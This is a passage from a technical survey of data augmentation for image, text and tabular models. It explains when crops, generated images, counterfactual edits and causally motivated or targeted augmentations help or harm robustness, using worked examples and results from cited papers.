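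On the original labels, the 50 worst-affected classes lost about 5 points of accuracy on average. On the more generous labels, which accept more answers as correct, the same classes lost about 1 point. The number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. For pictures of barn spiders, the model mostly switched from one acceptable answer to another as cropping became stronger. Its accuracy on these pictures fell from 63% to 47% on the original labels, but on the generous labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

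Even the count of 37 may be somewhat high. Kirichenko and colleagues define a class's loss as its best accuracy at any cropping strength minus its accuracy at the strongest setting. This number can't be negative, so random variation between settings makes losses look larger.

Some of the harm is real, though. For example, a small crop from a picture of a car may contain only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car". The model then learns to label wheels as cars, and its accuracy on the wheel class falls.

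This also explains why, when Balestriero and colleagues tried applying strong augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, the other classes still got worse. Cropping pictures of wheels more gently can't help much if the misleading examples are crops of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the augmentation for classes that the model had begun to predict too often, such as "car". Accuracy on the harmed classes improved by 2.5%.

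All these measurements use test pictures from the same source as the training data. Under distribution shift, the harm could be larger or smaller, depending on how common the affected classes are in the new domain. For example, a garage that needs to recognise wheels would benefit little from a gain in average accuracy on ImageNet.

A change can also remove useful information without making any label false. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which allowing smaller crops made networks rely more on texture, presumably because small crops seldom show an object's whole outline. Replacing the background of every wildlife picture removes information about habitat, which can be a genuine clue to the species.

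### Changes that plant a new cue

Generated images can carry traces of the program that made them, such as unnaturally smooth surfaces, and a classifier can learn to use them. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. Half of the cat pictures come from a generator that leaves a visible artefact, and all the other pictures are real. A rule that answers "cat" if the artefact is there and "dog" if it is not would classify 75% of the training set correctly.

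| Pictures | Share of training set | Rule's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated cats | 25% | Cat | Yes |
| Real cats | 25% | Dog | No |
| Real dogs | 50% | Dog | Yes |

The rule scores 75% in training without using any information about the animals. On real pictures, it always answers "dog" and scores 50%. More generally, if a fraction g of the cat pictures and a fraction h of the dog pictures come from the generator, the best rule of this kind scores ½ + |g − h|/2 in training, which is no better than guessing when g = h.

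The artefact can also harm a model that uses the animal's shape. Among the pictures without the artefact, there are twice as many dogs as cats, so its absence gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a dog. Suppose shape indicates the right class 60% of the time. A cat-like shape then gives odds of only 3 to 2 in favour of a cat, and the combined odds are 4 to 3 in favour of a dog. The most accurate rule for the training set therefore labels every picture without the artefact a dog. This rule scores 50% on real pictures, while shape alone would score 60%. If shape were right more than two thirds of the time, the best rule would follow it on real pictures, but would still underestimate the probability of a cat.

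Using the same share of generated pictures in every class prevents this problem, but another can remain when the pictures are meant to break a spurious correlation. For example, a dataset might have 100 real pictures of waterbirds, 95 over water and 5 over land, and 100 of landbirds, 95 over land and 5 over water. Adding 90 generated pictures of waterbirds over land and 90 of landbirds over water means that the background alone no longer predicts the label. The artefact alone doesn't predict it either, since each class has 90 generated pictures.

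The background and the artefact together still predict the class very well. A model can predict the class from the background in pictures without an artefact and reverse that prediction in pictures with one. This rule is correct for 185 of the 190 pictures in each class, or about 97%. But it is wrong for every real waterbird over land, which is the case the generated pictures were supposed to help with.

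Researchers have designed training methods to reduce this danger. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) describes one by Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2024), which trains a model first on a balanced set of generated images and then on real ones. The model never trains on a mixture of the two, so it has less opportunity to use the difference between them.

Luo and colleagues' own method does train a network on a mix of real and generated images. It groups similar training images within each class and uses a version of Stable Diffusion to generate more images like those in the rare groups. After training the network on the mix, it retrains only the last layer, on a set of generated images in which all the groups are equally common. An artefact found in every image of that set can't help to separate the classes, so this step may limit the damage from the mixed training.

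The results suggest that generated images can help a model much more than they harm it. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 89.5%, compared with 73.2% for ERM. On CelebA, a collection of portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.6% to 85.7%, although average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. A network that relied mainly on artefacts could not have achieved these scores on real test pictures, but the scores don't measure how much the remaining artefacts reduced accuracy.

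Generated pictures also helped in *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual changes to images. After further training on equal amounts of generated and ImageNet pictures, a ResNet-50 did better on real pictures with a distribution shift, with no significant loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The danger of a planted cue therefore depends on how the generated pictures are distributed among the classes and backgrounds, and on how easily a network can recognise them.

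### Edits that are too narrow

People can also choose each change by hand, which should avoid meaningless distortions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. A worker might turn "a dreadful horror film" into "a wonderful horror film" and change the label from negative to positive. Models trained only on the original reviews did poorly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Models trained on both did well on both and were less sensitive to mentions of genre.

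Suppose a film's genre predicts the verdict correctly in 80% of the original reviews. The workers reverse each verdict but leave the genre alone, so the same prediction is right in only 20% of the edited copies. In the combined data it is right half the time, so genre no longer helps a model predict the verdict.

Unfortunately, the same thing happens to any *useful* feature the workers leave alone. Suppose a grudging tone also predicts the verdict correctly in 80% of reviews of every kind of film. If the workers replace "dreadful" with "wonderful" but don't change the tone, its accuracy in the combined data also falls to 50%. Tone then does little to help the model predict verdicts during training, and the model may fail on reviews that express disapproval without an obviously negative adjective.

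Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, made this argument with a simple mathematical model and experiments on two sets of edited text. The features that people edited were useful across domains, but training on the edits could prevent a model from learning other useful features. They also found that edits can strengthen an existing spurious correlation. For example, adding "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another. If many workers do this, "not" becomes an even stronger predictor of contradiction in the training data, and a model may rely on it whatever the rest of the sentence means.

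Their work helps explain an earlier disappointing result. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) studied *natural language inference*, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained on data with hand-edited examples generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of unedited data, and sometimes did worse on especially difficult examples. The equal amounts matter because adding edited examples to the original data also makes the training set larger, which could itself improve results.

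Later researchers tried to make the edits more varied. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used a large language model to write many edits and a second model to filter out unsuitable ones. Training on the remaining edits improved robustness and accuracy on other datasets. This fits Joshi and He's view that narrow edits were the problem, though the larger number of examples may also have helped.

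### Checks a practitioner can run

Most of these failures can remain hidden in a single average score, but fairly cheap tests can detect many of them.

1. Remove the labels from a sample of altered examples and ask someone who knows the task to label them again. Frequent disagreement with the stored labels means that the change is too strong or of the wrong kind. For ambiguous pictures, let the person give more than one answer.

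2. Keep some types of change for the final test and don't use them for training or tuning. Mintun and colleagues recommend this because a benchmark with 15 corruptions is a very small sample of possible corruptions, however many pictures it contains. The reserved changes should look different from the training ones. It is also worth trying several strengths, since *CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of models can change with the severity of a contrast change.

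3. Test on real data from a domain that contributed nothing to training, and report accuracy on the original domains as well. If augmentation raises both by the amount usual for a better model, it has not added any effective robustness.

4. Compare the accuracy of each class with and without augmentation. Also count how often the model predicts each class wrongly, because the cause of a loss on wheels may be the augmentation of cars.

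5. Count the generated pictures in each class, and in each combination of class and suspected cue. Then train a small classifier to distinguish real pictures from generated ones. If it succeeds and the counts are uneven, the main model has a shortcut available. To find out whether it uses the shortcut, pass real test pictures through the generator with as little visible change as possible and see whether the predictions change.

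6. Compare hand-edited examples with an equal number of new, unedited ones. Leave out one kind of edit at a time, such as added negations, and test the model on the kind it has not seen.

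## When an augmentation acts like a real intervention

These checks can expose a bad augmentation after someone has chosen it, but we can use causal theory to work out in advance what a good one must do. The surest way to stop a classifier from recognising cows by their pasture would be to photograph cows in many different places, which is an intervention in the real world. Under certain conditions, editing the existing photographs gives equivalent training data.

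### The condition for equivalence

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, start from a causal graph with two branches:

- c → d → h_d → x
- c → y → h_y → x

Here x is the image, d is the domain (the landscape) and y is the label (the animal). The hidden common cause c might be the country where someone took the photograph. The domain causes the features h_d, such as the colours of grass or sand, and the label causes the features h_y, such as the animal's shape.

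A photographer in Switzerland will find more cows on grass than camels on sand, so h_d helps to predict the label in the training data. The correlation would vanish if someone assigned landscapes to animals at random, or randomised h_d directly by, say, spreading sand over a pasture. An augmentation comes too late for that, because the picture already exists, but it has the same effect if

**aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),**

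where f is the process that turns features into an image and do(h_d) replaces the domain-caused features with random values. The left side alters a finished image. The right side alters the domain-caused features first and then produces the image, with the label-caused features as they were. Ilse and colleagues call this condition *intervention-augmentation equivariance*.

Repainting the coloured digits satisfies it. If someone turns a finished red 7 green, the result is the same as if they had chosen green before drawing the 7. (The label itself influences the colour in that dataset, so the graph is slightly different, but random repainting removes this influence too.)

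The condition is harder to meet when features interact. Suppose a stronger dye darkens cell nuclei more than the tissue around them. Darkening the whole slide evenly would then not match any real change in the dye.

Ilse and colleagues use the same idea to explain a result by Tellez and colleagues (2019), who compared augmentations on tissue slides from nine laboratories. Random colour changes worked better than converting all slides to a standard colour. Standardising amounts to setting h_d to a fixed value, so the program must first estimate each slide's original colours. This estimate is difficult to make, and random changes don't require it.

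### Selecting augmentations that hide the domain

If an augmentation randomises h_d, the image should reveal less about its domain. Ilse and colleagues turned this into a selection procedure:

1. Split the data from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each augmentation on a list, train a classifier to predict the *domain*, applying that augmentation to its training images. Record its accuracy on the validation set, averaged over five runs.
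3. Select the augmentation with the lowest domain accuracy, along with any others within its standard error.

The label classifier then trains by ordinary ERM with the selected augmentations. The list had ten augmentations, including hue, contrast, rotation and flips. The table gives percentage accuracy on domains not used in training.

| Dataset | ERM | All ten augmentations | Selected augmentations |
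|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 70.5 | 95.9 |
| Coloured digits | 17.1 | 65.4 | 74.1 |
| PACS | 67.1 | 58.8 | 74.9 |

The choice of augmentation was clear on the rotated digits, where each domain is a different angle. Random rotation cut domain accuracy to about 65%, while every other augmentation left it at 89% or more. The same test can also be used to set the strength of an augmentation. When the training digits were at 30°, 60° and 90°, domain accuracy was 92.6% after random rotations of up to 15° either way and 51.7% after rotations over the full circle.

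The 74.1% result on the coloured digits shows that randomising colour works, but it is weak evidence for the selection procedure, which may have picked hue partly by luck. Both training domains are half red and half green, so colour alone doesn't reveal the domain. The only clue is whether colour and shape suggest the same label. They do in 70% of images in one domain (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 65% in the other, so even a perfect domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. In the experiment, all ten augmentations gave an accuracy between 50.0% and 50.4%. The procedure selected hue changes and small shifts in position, with rotation only about 0.002 percentage points behind.

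The PACS results raise a similar doubt. The procedure selected changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, but the domain classifier still identified the domain about 96% of the time after each change, and horizontal flips fell less than 0.1 points short of being selected. Ilse and colleagues also pooled the domain results over all four choices of test domain, so pictures from each test domain influenced the selection. Still, the colour changes clearly helped the label classifier, especially on sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%.

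The guarantee holds only if the augmentation alters all of h_d and none of h_y, and Ilse and colleagues concede that this usually can't be verified in a real application. Low domain accuracy doesn't prove it either, since an augmentation that turned every image black would hide the domain perfectly but also erase h_y.

Ilse and colleagues suspect that using all ten augmentations at once did badly because some combinations destroyed h_y. On PACS, random rotation alone caused a drastic drop in performance. Rotating a horse doesn't change its label, but it removes a cue that a model can use, since horses in pictures usually stand upright. The researchers conclude that "label-preserving" does not adequately describe a good augmentation.

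### Learning from one domain with enough transformations

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, avoid specifying a full causal graph. They assume only that

**Y = m(g(X), η),**

where g(X) is the part of the input that determines the label, called the causal feature, and η is noise independent of g(X). The functions m and g and the distribution of the noise are the same in every domain. Anything else about the inputs may change, including their correlation with the noise.

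A *causal invariant transformation* is a change T with g(T(x)) = g(x). People can often recognise one without a formula for g. For example, a new background clearly doesn't change the outline of a cow, even though nobody can say which pixels make up that outline in every photograph.

Suppose a set of such transformations can turn any input into any other input with the same causal feature in a finite number of steps. Wang and colleagues call this a *causal essential set*. Among the models whose predictions don't change under any transformation in the set, take the one with the lowest average loss on a single training domain. Wang and colleagues prove that this model has the smallest possible worst-case loss over all domains that fit the assumption.

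The proof has two parts. First, the model must give the same prediction for any two inputs with the same causal feature g(X), so it can depend only on g(X). Second, for every possible domain there is another with the same distribution of inputs in which the rest of the input carries no information about the label beyond what g(X) provides. In that second domain, no model has a lower loss than the best model based on g(X), which has the same loss in both domains. Any other model's worst-case loss is therefore at least as high.

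For the coloured digits, let g(X) be the drawing without its colour. The red-green swap alone is then an essential set, because swapping once gives the other coloured version of the image and swapping again restores the original. A model whose predictions don't change under the swap can use only shape, so it can learn the 75% rule from either training domain alone.

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty. Their method, RICE, minimises

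**average loss + λ · average of max D(h(x), h(T(x))),**

where h is the model, D measures the difference between two predictions, λ is a weight, and the maximum is over the available transformations.

One test of RICE used a ten-class set of coloured digits. In training, each digit had its own two stroke colours and two background colours, but the test colours were random. The transformation replaced each image with its original black-and-white version. RICE scored 96.9% and ERM only 13.3%, although both trained on the same coloured and black-and-white images. Adding black-and-white copies does not break the link between colour and label in the coloured images, as random repainting would, so a network can still use colour for those images and shape for the copies. RICE penalises the network for treating the two versions of an image differently.

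On PACS, Wang and colleagues made the altered versions with CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another. RICE averaged 88.4% accuracy, against 85.5% for ERM and about 85.7% for ERM with the generated pictures added. So here too, almost all of the gain came from comparing the two versions of each picture.

Protecting a model against the worst case can reduce its accuracy in milder ones. In one simulation, the label was the area of a triangle plus noise, and the triangle's angle was correlated with the noise. ERM had the lowest error when the test data had a similar correlation and the highest when the correlation reversed, while RICE's error stayed almost constant. This trade-off may also explain why Wang and colleagues list rotation as a suitable transformation for recognising horses, whereas Ilse and colleagues found it harmful. The worst case includes upside-down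 horses, which PACS doesn't test.

### Content and style without labels

Augmentation has a larger role in *contrastive learning*, which trains a network without labels. A program makes two altered copies of each image, and the network learns to represent copies of the same image similarly and copies of different images differently. Engineers can then train a simple classifier on these representations.

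von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such a network learns in the ideal case. They divide the hidden variables behind an image into *content*, which the augmentations never change, and *style*, which they may change. Content may influence style, but not the reverse. Their idealised training objective is to minimise

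**average of ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖² − H(r(x)),**

where r(x) is the network's representation of an image, x′ is an altered version of the image, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out the representations are. The first term penalises the network for representing anything that the augmentation changes. By itself, it would allow the network to represent all images identically. The entropy term prevents this and rewards the network for keeping all the content. Common contrastive losses approximate this objective when there are many examples.

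The theorem says that the resulting representation is an invertible function of the content, so it contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and it has four further conditions:

- The process that turns the hidden variables into an image is smooth and invertible.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and practically all combinations of their values can occur.
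- Every style variable has some chance of changing, alone or in a group. When a group changes, it must be able to reach any nearby combination of values.
- The representation has exactly as many dimensions as the content.

The third condition matters most for choosing augmentations. If hue and brightness always changed in step, for example, some combination of them would stay constant, and the network could keep that combination as if it were content.

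The theorem doesn't guarantee that the content is what the user wants. If the augmentations only rotate the coloured digits, colour never changes and so counts as content. Random repainting makes colour a style variable, and the network learns to ignore it. Redrawing each digit as a different one would make shape a style variable too, and the network would discard the only reliable cue. (Strictly, the theorem covers continuous variables, not a choice between two colours.)

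In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues recovered the content almost perfectly from the representation (R² of 0.98 to 1.00). When style depended on content, they could also predict much of the style (R² of 0.80), because the content carried information about the style.

Realistic augmentations did worse. The researchers rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as teapots and hares, with varying positions, rotations and colours. They trained networks on altered pairs, then tried to predict the object's class from the networks' representations. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

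| Augmentation | Accuracy on object class |
|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% |
| Rotation of the image | 33% |
| Large crops | 28% |
| Small crops | 14% |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 97% |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% |

None of these changes is meant to alter the class, so in theory the representation should always keep it as content. It did whenever the researchers changed the hidden variables directly and rendered the scene again. Edits to finished images, however, can change several variables together, and they produce colours that no rendered scene would have. Networks trained with these edits relied on easier cues instead. After training with small crops, the representation encoded the background's hue perfectly but contained no information about the class.

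Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging, where standard augmentations may leave a scanner's characteristics untouched. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) describes one response, which uses causal image synthesis to make pairs that differ as images from different scanners would. Across five datasets of chest X-rays and mammograms, networks trained on these pairs were more robust to changes in how the images were acquired than networks trained with generic transformations.

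### Estimating causal effects

Sometimes the aim is to find out how much an outcome would change if somebody changed one of its causes. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, study the case where a hidden variable C influences both the measured quantities X and the outcome Y:

**Y = f(X) + ε(C) + noise**

The function f is the causal effect. Ordinary regression does not separate f from the influence of C, and the resulting error is called *confounding bias*. An augmentation is *outcome-invariant* if f(altered x) = f(x). With such an augmentation, altering X and keeping the recorded Y gives the same distribution as intervening on the process that generates X.

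For example, suppose a farm's yield is the amount of fertiliser plus the quality of the soil, which nobody has measured. Good soil also makes farmers richer, so the price of a farmer's car is soil quality plus unrelated influences. Fertiliser, soil quality and the unrelated influences are independent, each with variance 1. A regression of yield on fertiliser and car price gives fertiliser the correct coefficient of 1. But it gives car price a coefficient of 1/2 (its covariance with yield, 1, divided by its variance, 2), even though car price has no effect on yield.

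Adding random noise with variance v to the car prices, while leaving the yields unchanged, changes the car-price coefficient to 1/(2 + v), which is 1/4 for v = 2 and 1/10 for v = 8. Adding noise to a column unrelated to soil quality wouldn't reduce the bias. Adding it to the fertiliser column would do harm, because fertiliser does affect yield. Noise with variance 1 would reduce the fertiliser coefficient from the correct 1 to 1/2.

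Akbar and colleagues prove the general version for linear models with Gaussian variables and unlimited data. Outcome-invariant augmentation never increases the squared error in the estimated effect, and it reduces that error exactly when it changes X in a direction correlated with the hidden influence. They also propose penalizing models whose errors vary systematically with the random alterations. In the linear case, the penalty prepares the model for the worst alteration in a wider range than the one applied, which reduces the bias further.

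They tested both methods on 12 datasets from an optical device in which a screen shows images of 3 × 3 pixels and a light sensor measures a voltage. A hidden variable controls two LEDs, one affecting the recorded image and the other the sensor. Ordinary regression had an average error of 0.83, where 0 means a perfect estimate of the effect. Adding noise to the pixels reduced the error to 0.71, and shuffling the pixels reduced it to 0.51, with standard errors of 0.08 to 0.09. The penalty lowered the error further with noise, to about 0.64, but not with shuffling.

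Because of the theorem, Akbar and colleagues suggest using outcome-invariant augmentations generously, in the hope that some will alter the spurious features. The poor results Ilse and colleagues got from combining all ten augmentations don't necessarily contradict this advice. The theorem concerns the error in a causal effect, while Ilse and colleagues measured accuracy in new domains, where a non-causal cue such as upright posture can still be useful. A combination of ten strong distortions may also fail to be outcome-invariant.

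*Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) uses causal knowledge to generate new examples for tables of numbers by shuffling the errors of fitted models. In the farm example, one could predict yield from fertiliser alone, then randomly reassign the prediction errors among the farms. This is valid only if the errors are additive and independent of fertiliser. The paper reports more accurate predictions and gives theoretical support for linear Gaussian models.

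### When a condition fails

The coloured digits show what happens if an augmentation damages a cause of the label. Suppose a careless image editor repaints a fraction r of the training digits by coin toss, and also redraws a fraction s of them as random digits, keeping the old labels. Colour's agreement with the label is still 0.85 − 0.35r, but shape's falls to 0.75 − 0.25s. The most accurate rule follows shape only if

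**r > (2 + 5s) / 7.**

With no redrawing, the threshold is 2/7, as before, so repainting 40% of the digits is enough to make shape the better predictor. If the editor also redraws 40% of them, colour agrees with the label in 71% of the images and shape in 65%. The best rule then follows colour and scores 10% at test. If the editor repaints every digit by coin toss, the best rule follows shape for any s below 100%, although a large s makes shape harder to learn from limited data.

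Overlooking a cue can do just as much damage. Suppose each digit also has one of two background colours. In each domain, the background colour agrees with the label as often as the stroke colour does, and the background and stroke colours are independent given the label and domain.

| Randomly repainted | Most accurate rule in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Majority of shape, stroke colour and background | 91.25% | 14.5% |
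| Strokes only | Background | 85% | 10% |
| Strokes and background | Shape | 75% | 75% |

Repainting only the strokes makes the test result slightly worse. Shape used to determine the prediction when the misleading stroke and background colours disagreed, but now the background always determines it. This doesn't contradict the theorem about causal effects, because that theorem concerns squared error in a linear model. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of misleading cues in language models, cites a similar finding by Li and colleagues that weakening one cue made models depend more on others.

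In the theorems' terms, repainting the strokes is a causal invariant transformation, but repaintings alone don't form an essential set because they never change the background. For the same reason, a contrastive network would keep the background as content.

When the misleading information is spread over many features, an augmentation can help even if it disrupts only some of them. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five features caused by the domain and five caused by the label, then added strong noise to some of them in training. Adding noise to all five domain-caused features worked as well as removing them. Adding it to at least three was enough to beat ERM, in some cases even when label-caused features also received noise.

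### Edits by image generators

Text-guided generators don't always produce useful interventions of this kind, even though a user can ask for a new background and the same animal. Yuan and colleagues also tested their approach on NICO++, a set of photographs taken in settings such as grass, water and dim light, training a small network on one setting at a time. ERM averaged 61.0%. The best edits with Stable Diffusion raised this to 66.2%, but simpler prompts with the same editing method gave only 61.4%, and InstructPix2Pix, which follows written editing instructions, gave 60.2%.

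Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels alone can't determine how a picture would have looked if one feature had been different, so better generators can't remove this limit. For example, suppose snow and thick coats appear together. Removing the snow should change the clothing if snow causes people to wear coats, but not if both depend on the country. Both explanations can fit the same photographs. Even knowing the causal graph of the features doesn't guarantee a correct edit. Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for an approximation that preserves the features the user cares about, which the user has to specify.

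## Choosing augmentations with domain knowledge

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that an edit should preserve more than the causes of the label. They say that keeping only the animal in a wildlife photograph and replacing everything behind it discards too much. The habitat doesn't cause the label, but it helps identify the species, since wild elephants live in Kenyan savannas and not in Guatemalan forests. Many pictures from wildlife cameras are so dark, blurred or obstructed that the habitat is one of the best remaining clues.

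### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues sort features into four kinds, according to whether a feature's distribution differs between domains and whether the feature helps to predict the label across the whole population of domains, including those that supplied no training data. The four kinds are shown here for wildlife cameras, where each camera is a domain.

| | Helps to predict the label | Doesn't help |
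|---|---|---|
| Same distribution in every domain | Object features (the animal's shape) | Noise (which way the animal faces) |
| Different distributions | Useful domain-specific features (the habitat) | Misleading domain-specific features (two trees in view or three) |

A misleading feature is unrelated to the label across all cameras, but it can be correlated with the label among the few cameras in the training set. For example, if the only training camera with three trees in view stands beside an elephant path, the trees will be correlated with elephants in the training data, but that correlation won't carry over to new cameras.

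Augmentations then differ in what they randomise:

- *Generic augmentation* varies only the noise, as when a program flips a picture from left to right.
- *Domain-invariant augmentation* randomises all the domain-specific features, so the model loses the habitat along with the trees.
- *Targeted augmentation* randomises the misleading domain-specific features and keeps the useful ones.

The equivariance condition of Ilse and colleagues, which asks for random values of everything the domain causes, describes domain-invariant augmentation in this sense.

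### Too many features and too few domains

Gao and colleagues use a linear model to work out how much each kind of augmentation helps. Every domain has a hidden profile μ, a list of numbers that describe its habitat, lighting and so on. The numbers come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². An image shows its domain's profile only approximately, with added noise of variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is above 1 when domains differ from each other more than images within a domain do. The label is

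**y = effect of the object features + β · μ_useful + noise,**

where μ_useful is the useful part of the profile and β contains its weights. The misleading part has no effect on the label.

The model trains on D domains with unlimited examples from each, so only domains are in short supply. Its *excess risk* is its average squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. Let p be the number of domain-specific features and k the number of useful ones among them, and let

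**C = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²).**

Gao and colleagues prove three results about the expected excess risk:

- Without augmentation, it is at least C · (1 − D/p) whenever D is smaller than p (Theorem 1). The same holds for generic augmentation, which leads to the same model when examples are unlimited.
- With targeted augmentation, it is at most C · [1/D + 2(k + 2) ln(4Dk) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)] (Theorem 2). Here γ² must be above 1 and r is any number between 0 and 1, but D must exceed 2(k + 2) ln(4Dk) / (1 − r)². A larger r therefore gives a lower bound but requires more domains.
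- With domain-invariant augmentation, it is exactly C, however many domains there are (Theorem 4).

Suppose γ² = 10, there are 5 useful and 500 misleading features, and the model trains on 200 domains. With r = 0.2, Theorem 2 requires more than 14 · ln(4000) / 0.64 ≈ 181 domains, so it applies.

| Augmentation | Calculation | Excess risk as a share of C |
|---|---|---|
| None or generic | 1 − 200/505 | At least 0.60 |
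| Targeted | 1/200 + 116/(200 · 3²) | At most about 0.07 |
| Domain-invariant | – | Exactly 1 |

Even the best linear model loses C/γ², or 0.1 C, because it captures the habitat only approximately. Ordinary training adds at least six times that amount.

The proof shows where the extra error comes from. A direction in feature space is a combination of features, such as "wetter and with more trees". If the variance of the training profiles in a direction is s times the variance in the whole population, the part of β in that direction contributes ((1 − s)/(1 + γ²s))² of its maximum to the excess risk. With γ² = 10, this fraction is only 0.007 if the training domains have half the usual variance, but it is 1 if they don't vary in that direction at all. Two hundred domains can cover only 200 of the 505 independent directions, and the other 305 contain, on average, 60% of β. Within the directions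 the domains do cover, useful and misleading features occur together, and the model gives weight to both. Targeted augmentation leaves only five directions to learn, so 200 domains are plenty.

The same formula never exceeds 1, so with unlimited examples, ordinary training is never worse than randomising every domain-specific feature. Simulations with 100,000 examples agreed with the theory. With only 5,000, generic augmentation helped somewhat because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat ordinary training at this size when there were few domains. Targeted augmentation had a large advantage at both sample sizes.

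The theory applies less widely than these results might suggest. Theorem 2 requires at least 29 training domains even with a single useful feature, but one of the real datasets below has three hospitals and another has nine microphones. The model also assumes that new domains come from the same population as the training domains, but on the coloured digits the link between colour and label reversed at test. Gao and colleagues aim for good average accuracy over new domains, and they think a wildlife survey is unlikely ever to encounter a shift as drastic as Kenyan animals in Guatemala.

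Because of this aim, a useful feature need not be invariant. In the linear model, images from the same domain differ in their habitat features only by noise, so these features don't help predict the label within a domain. The average label for a given feature value changes from domain to domain, so habitat is a variant feature, and a method that kept only invariant features would discard it.

### Animals, tumours and birds

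Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real tasks.

The iWildCam dataset has training pictures from 243 cameras, and the task is to identify the species from 182 classes. The augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty picture from a training camera that has also recorded that species. This changes the individual trees and rocks but roughly preserves the habitat. The labels show which cameras have recorded which species, and an automatic detector followed by a segmentation model outlined the animals. Pasting only within the same country, based on the cameras' approximate coordinates, gave almost the same result, so the species rule seems to preserve geography.

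For the tumour patches, known as Camelyon17, the program estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains, changes these amounts slightly at random, and converts them back into colours. The shapes of the cells stay the same. This matters because cancer stage affects how the tissue looks and also differs between hospitals, so an augmentation that made the hospitals' tissue look alike would destroy evidence of disease. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage, while nearly half of those at the third had a later one.

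The third dataset, BirdCalls, consists of five-second recordings of 31 species from the Amazon, Hawaii and the north-eastern United States. The program turns each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time, cuts out the call using expert-drawn boxes, and pastes it onto a birdless recording from the same region. It then shifts the picture's colours to imitate different microphone settings. The model can still infer the region from the insects in the background, which is helpful because few of the species occur in more than one region.

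The table gives results on new domains. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over the classes, so rare species count as much as common ones. The other methods include RandAugment, several ways of mixing images, and invariant risk minimisation.

| Dataset | Best other method | Targeted augmentation | Pasting onto any background |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 33.3 | 36.5 | 34.7 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 75.3 | 90.5 | – |
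| BirdCalls (macro F1) | 31.8 | 37.8 | 33.7 |

Ignoring habitat, as in the last column, lowers the score by 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. This cruder version still beat every other method, as well as training without augmentation, which scored 30.2 and 27.8. On iWildCam, breaking the link with individual cameras therefore added 4.5 points, and keeping the habitat added another 1.8. In the theory with unlimited examples, randomising everything could not have helped at all. BirdCalls has only 2,089 training clips, so it is probably closer to the small simulation.

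Targeted augmentation's lead on Camelyon17 may be smaller than it looks, because the 82.0% that RandAugment-style changes reached in Liu and colleagues' experiments is rather uncertain. The evidence is firmer on iWildCam, where targeted augmentation also added effective robustness and generic augmentations did not.

The gains shrink when the starting model is stronger. Gao and colleagues also adapted CLIP, a large model trained on captioned web images. Targeted augmentation raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17. Even without the augmentation, CLIP did better than the smaller networks with it.

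### Pretraining first

Pretraining might make targeted augmentation unnecessary. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) compared the two and then combined them. They trained networks first on unlabelled data with generic augmentations, then on labelled data with targeted ones. Besides the animals and tumours, they studied astronomical objects such as supernovae, which a program has to classify by how their brightness changes over time. Astronomers have labels mainly for bright, nearby objects, but most objects a telescope records are faint and distant.

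| Training | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | Astronomy (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| ERM with targeted augmentation | 36.1 | 90.5 | 67.5 |
| Pretraining, then ordinary training | 31.2 | 91.4 | 67.8 |
| Pretraining, then targeted augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |

On the tumour patches, pretraining alone did about as well as augmentation based on knowledge of the dyes, but pretraining hardly helped on iWildCam. In astronomy, pretraining and augmentation based on domain knowledge each added about 6 points, and using both added nearly 19.

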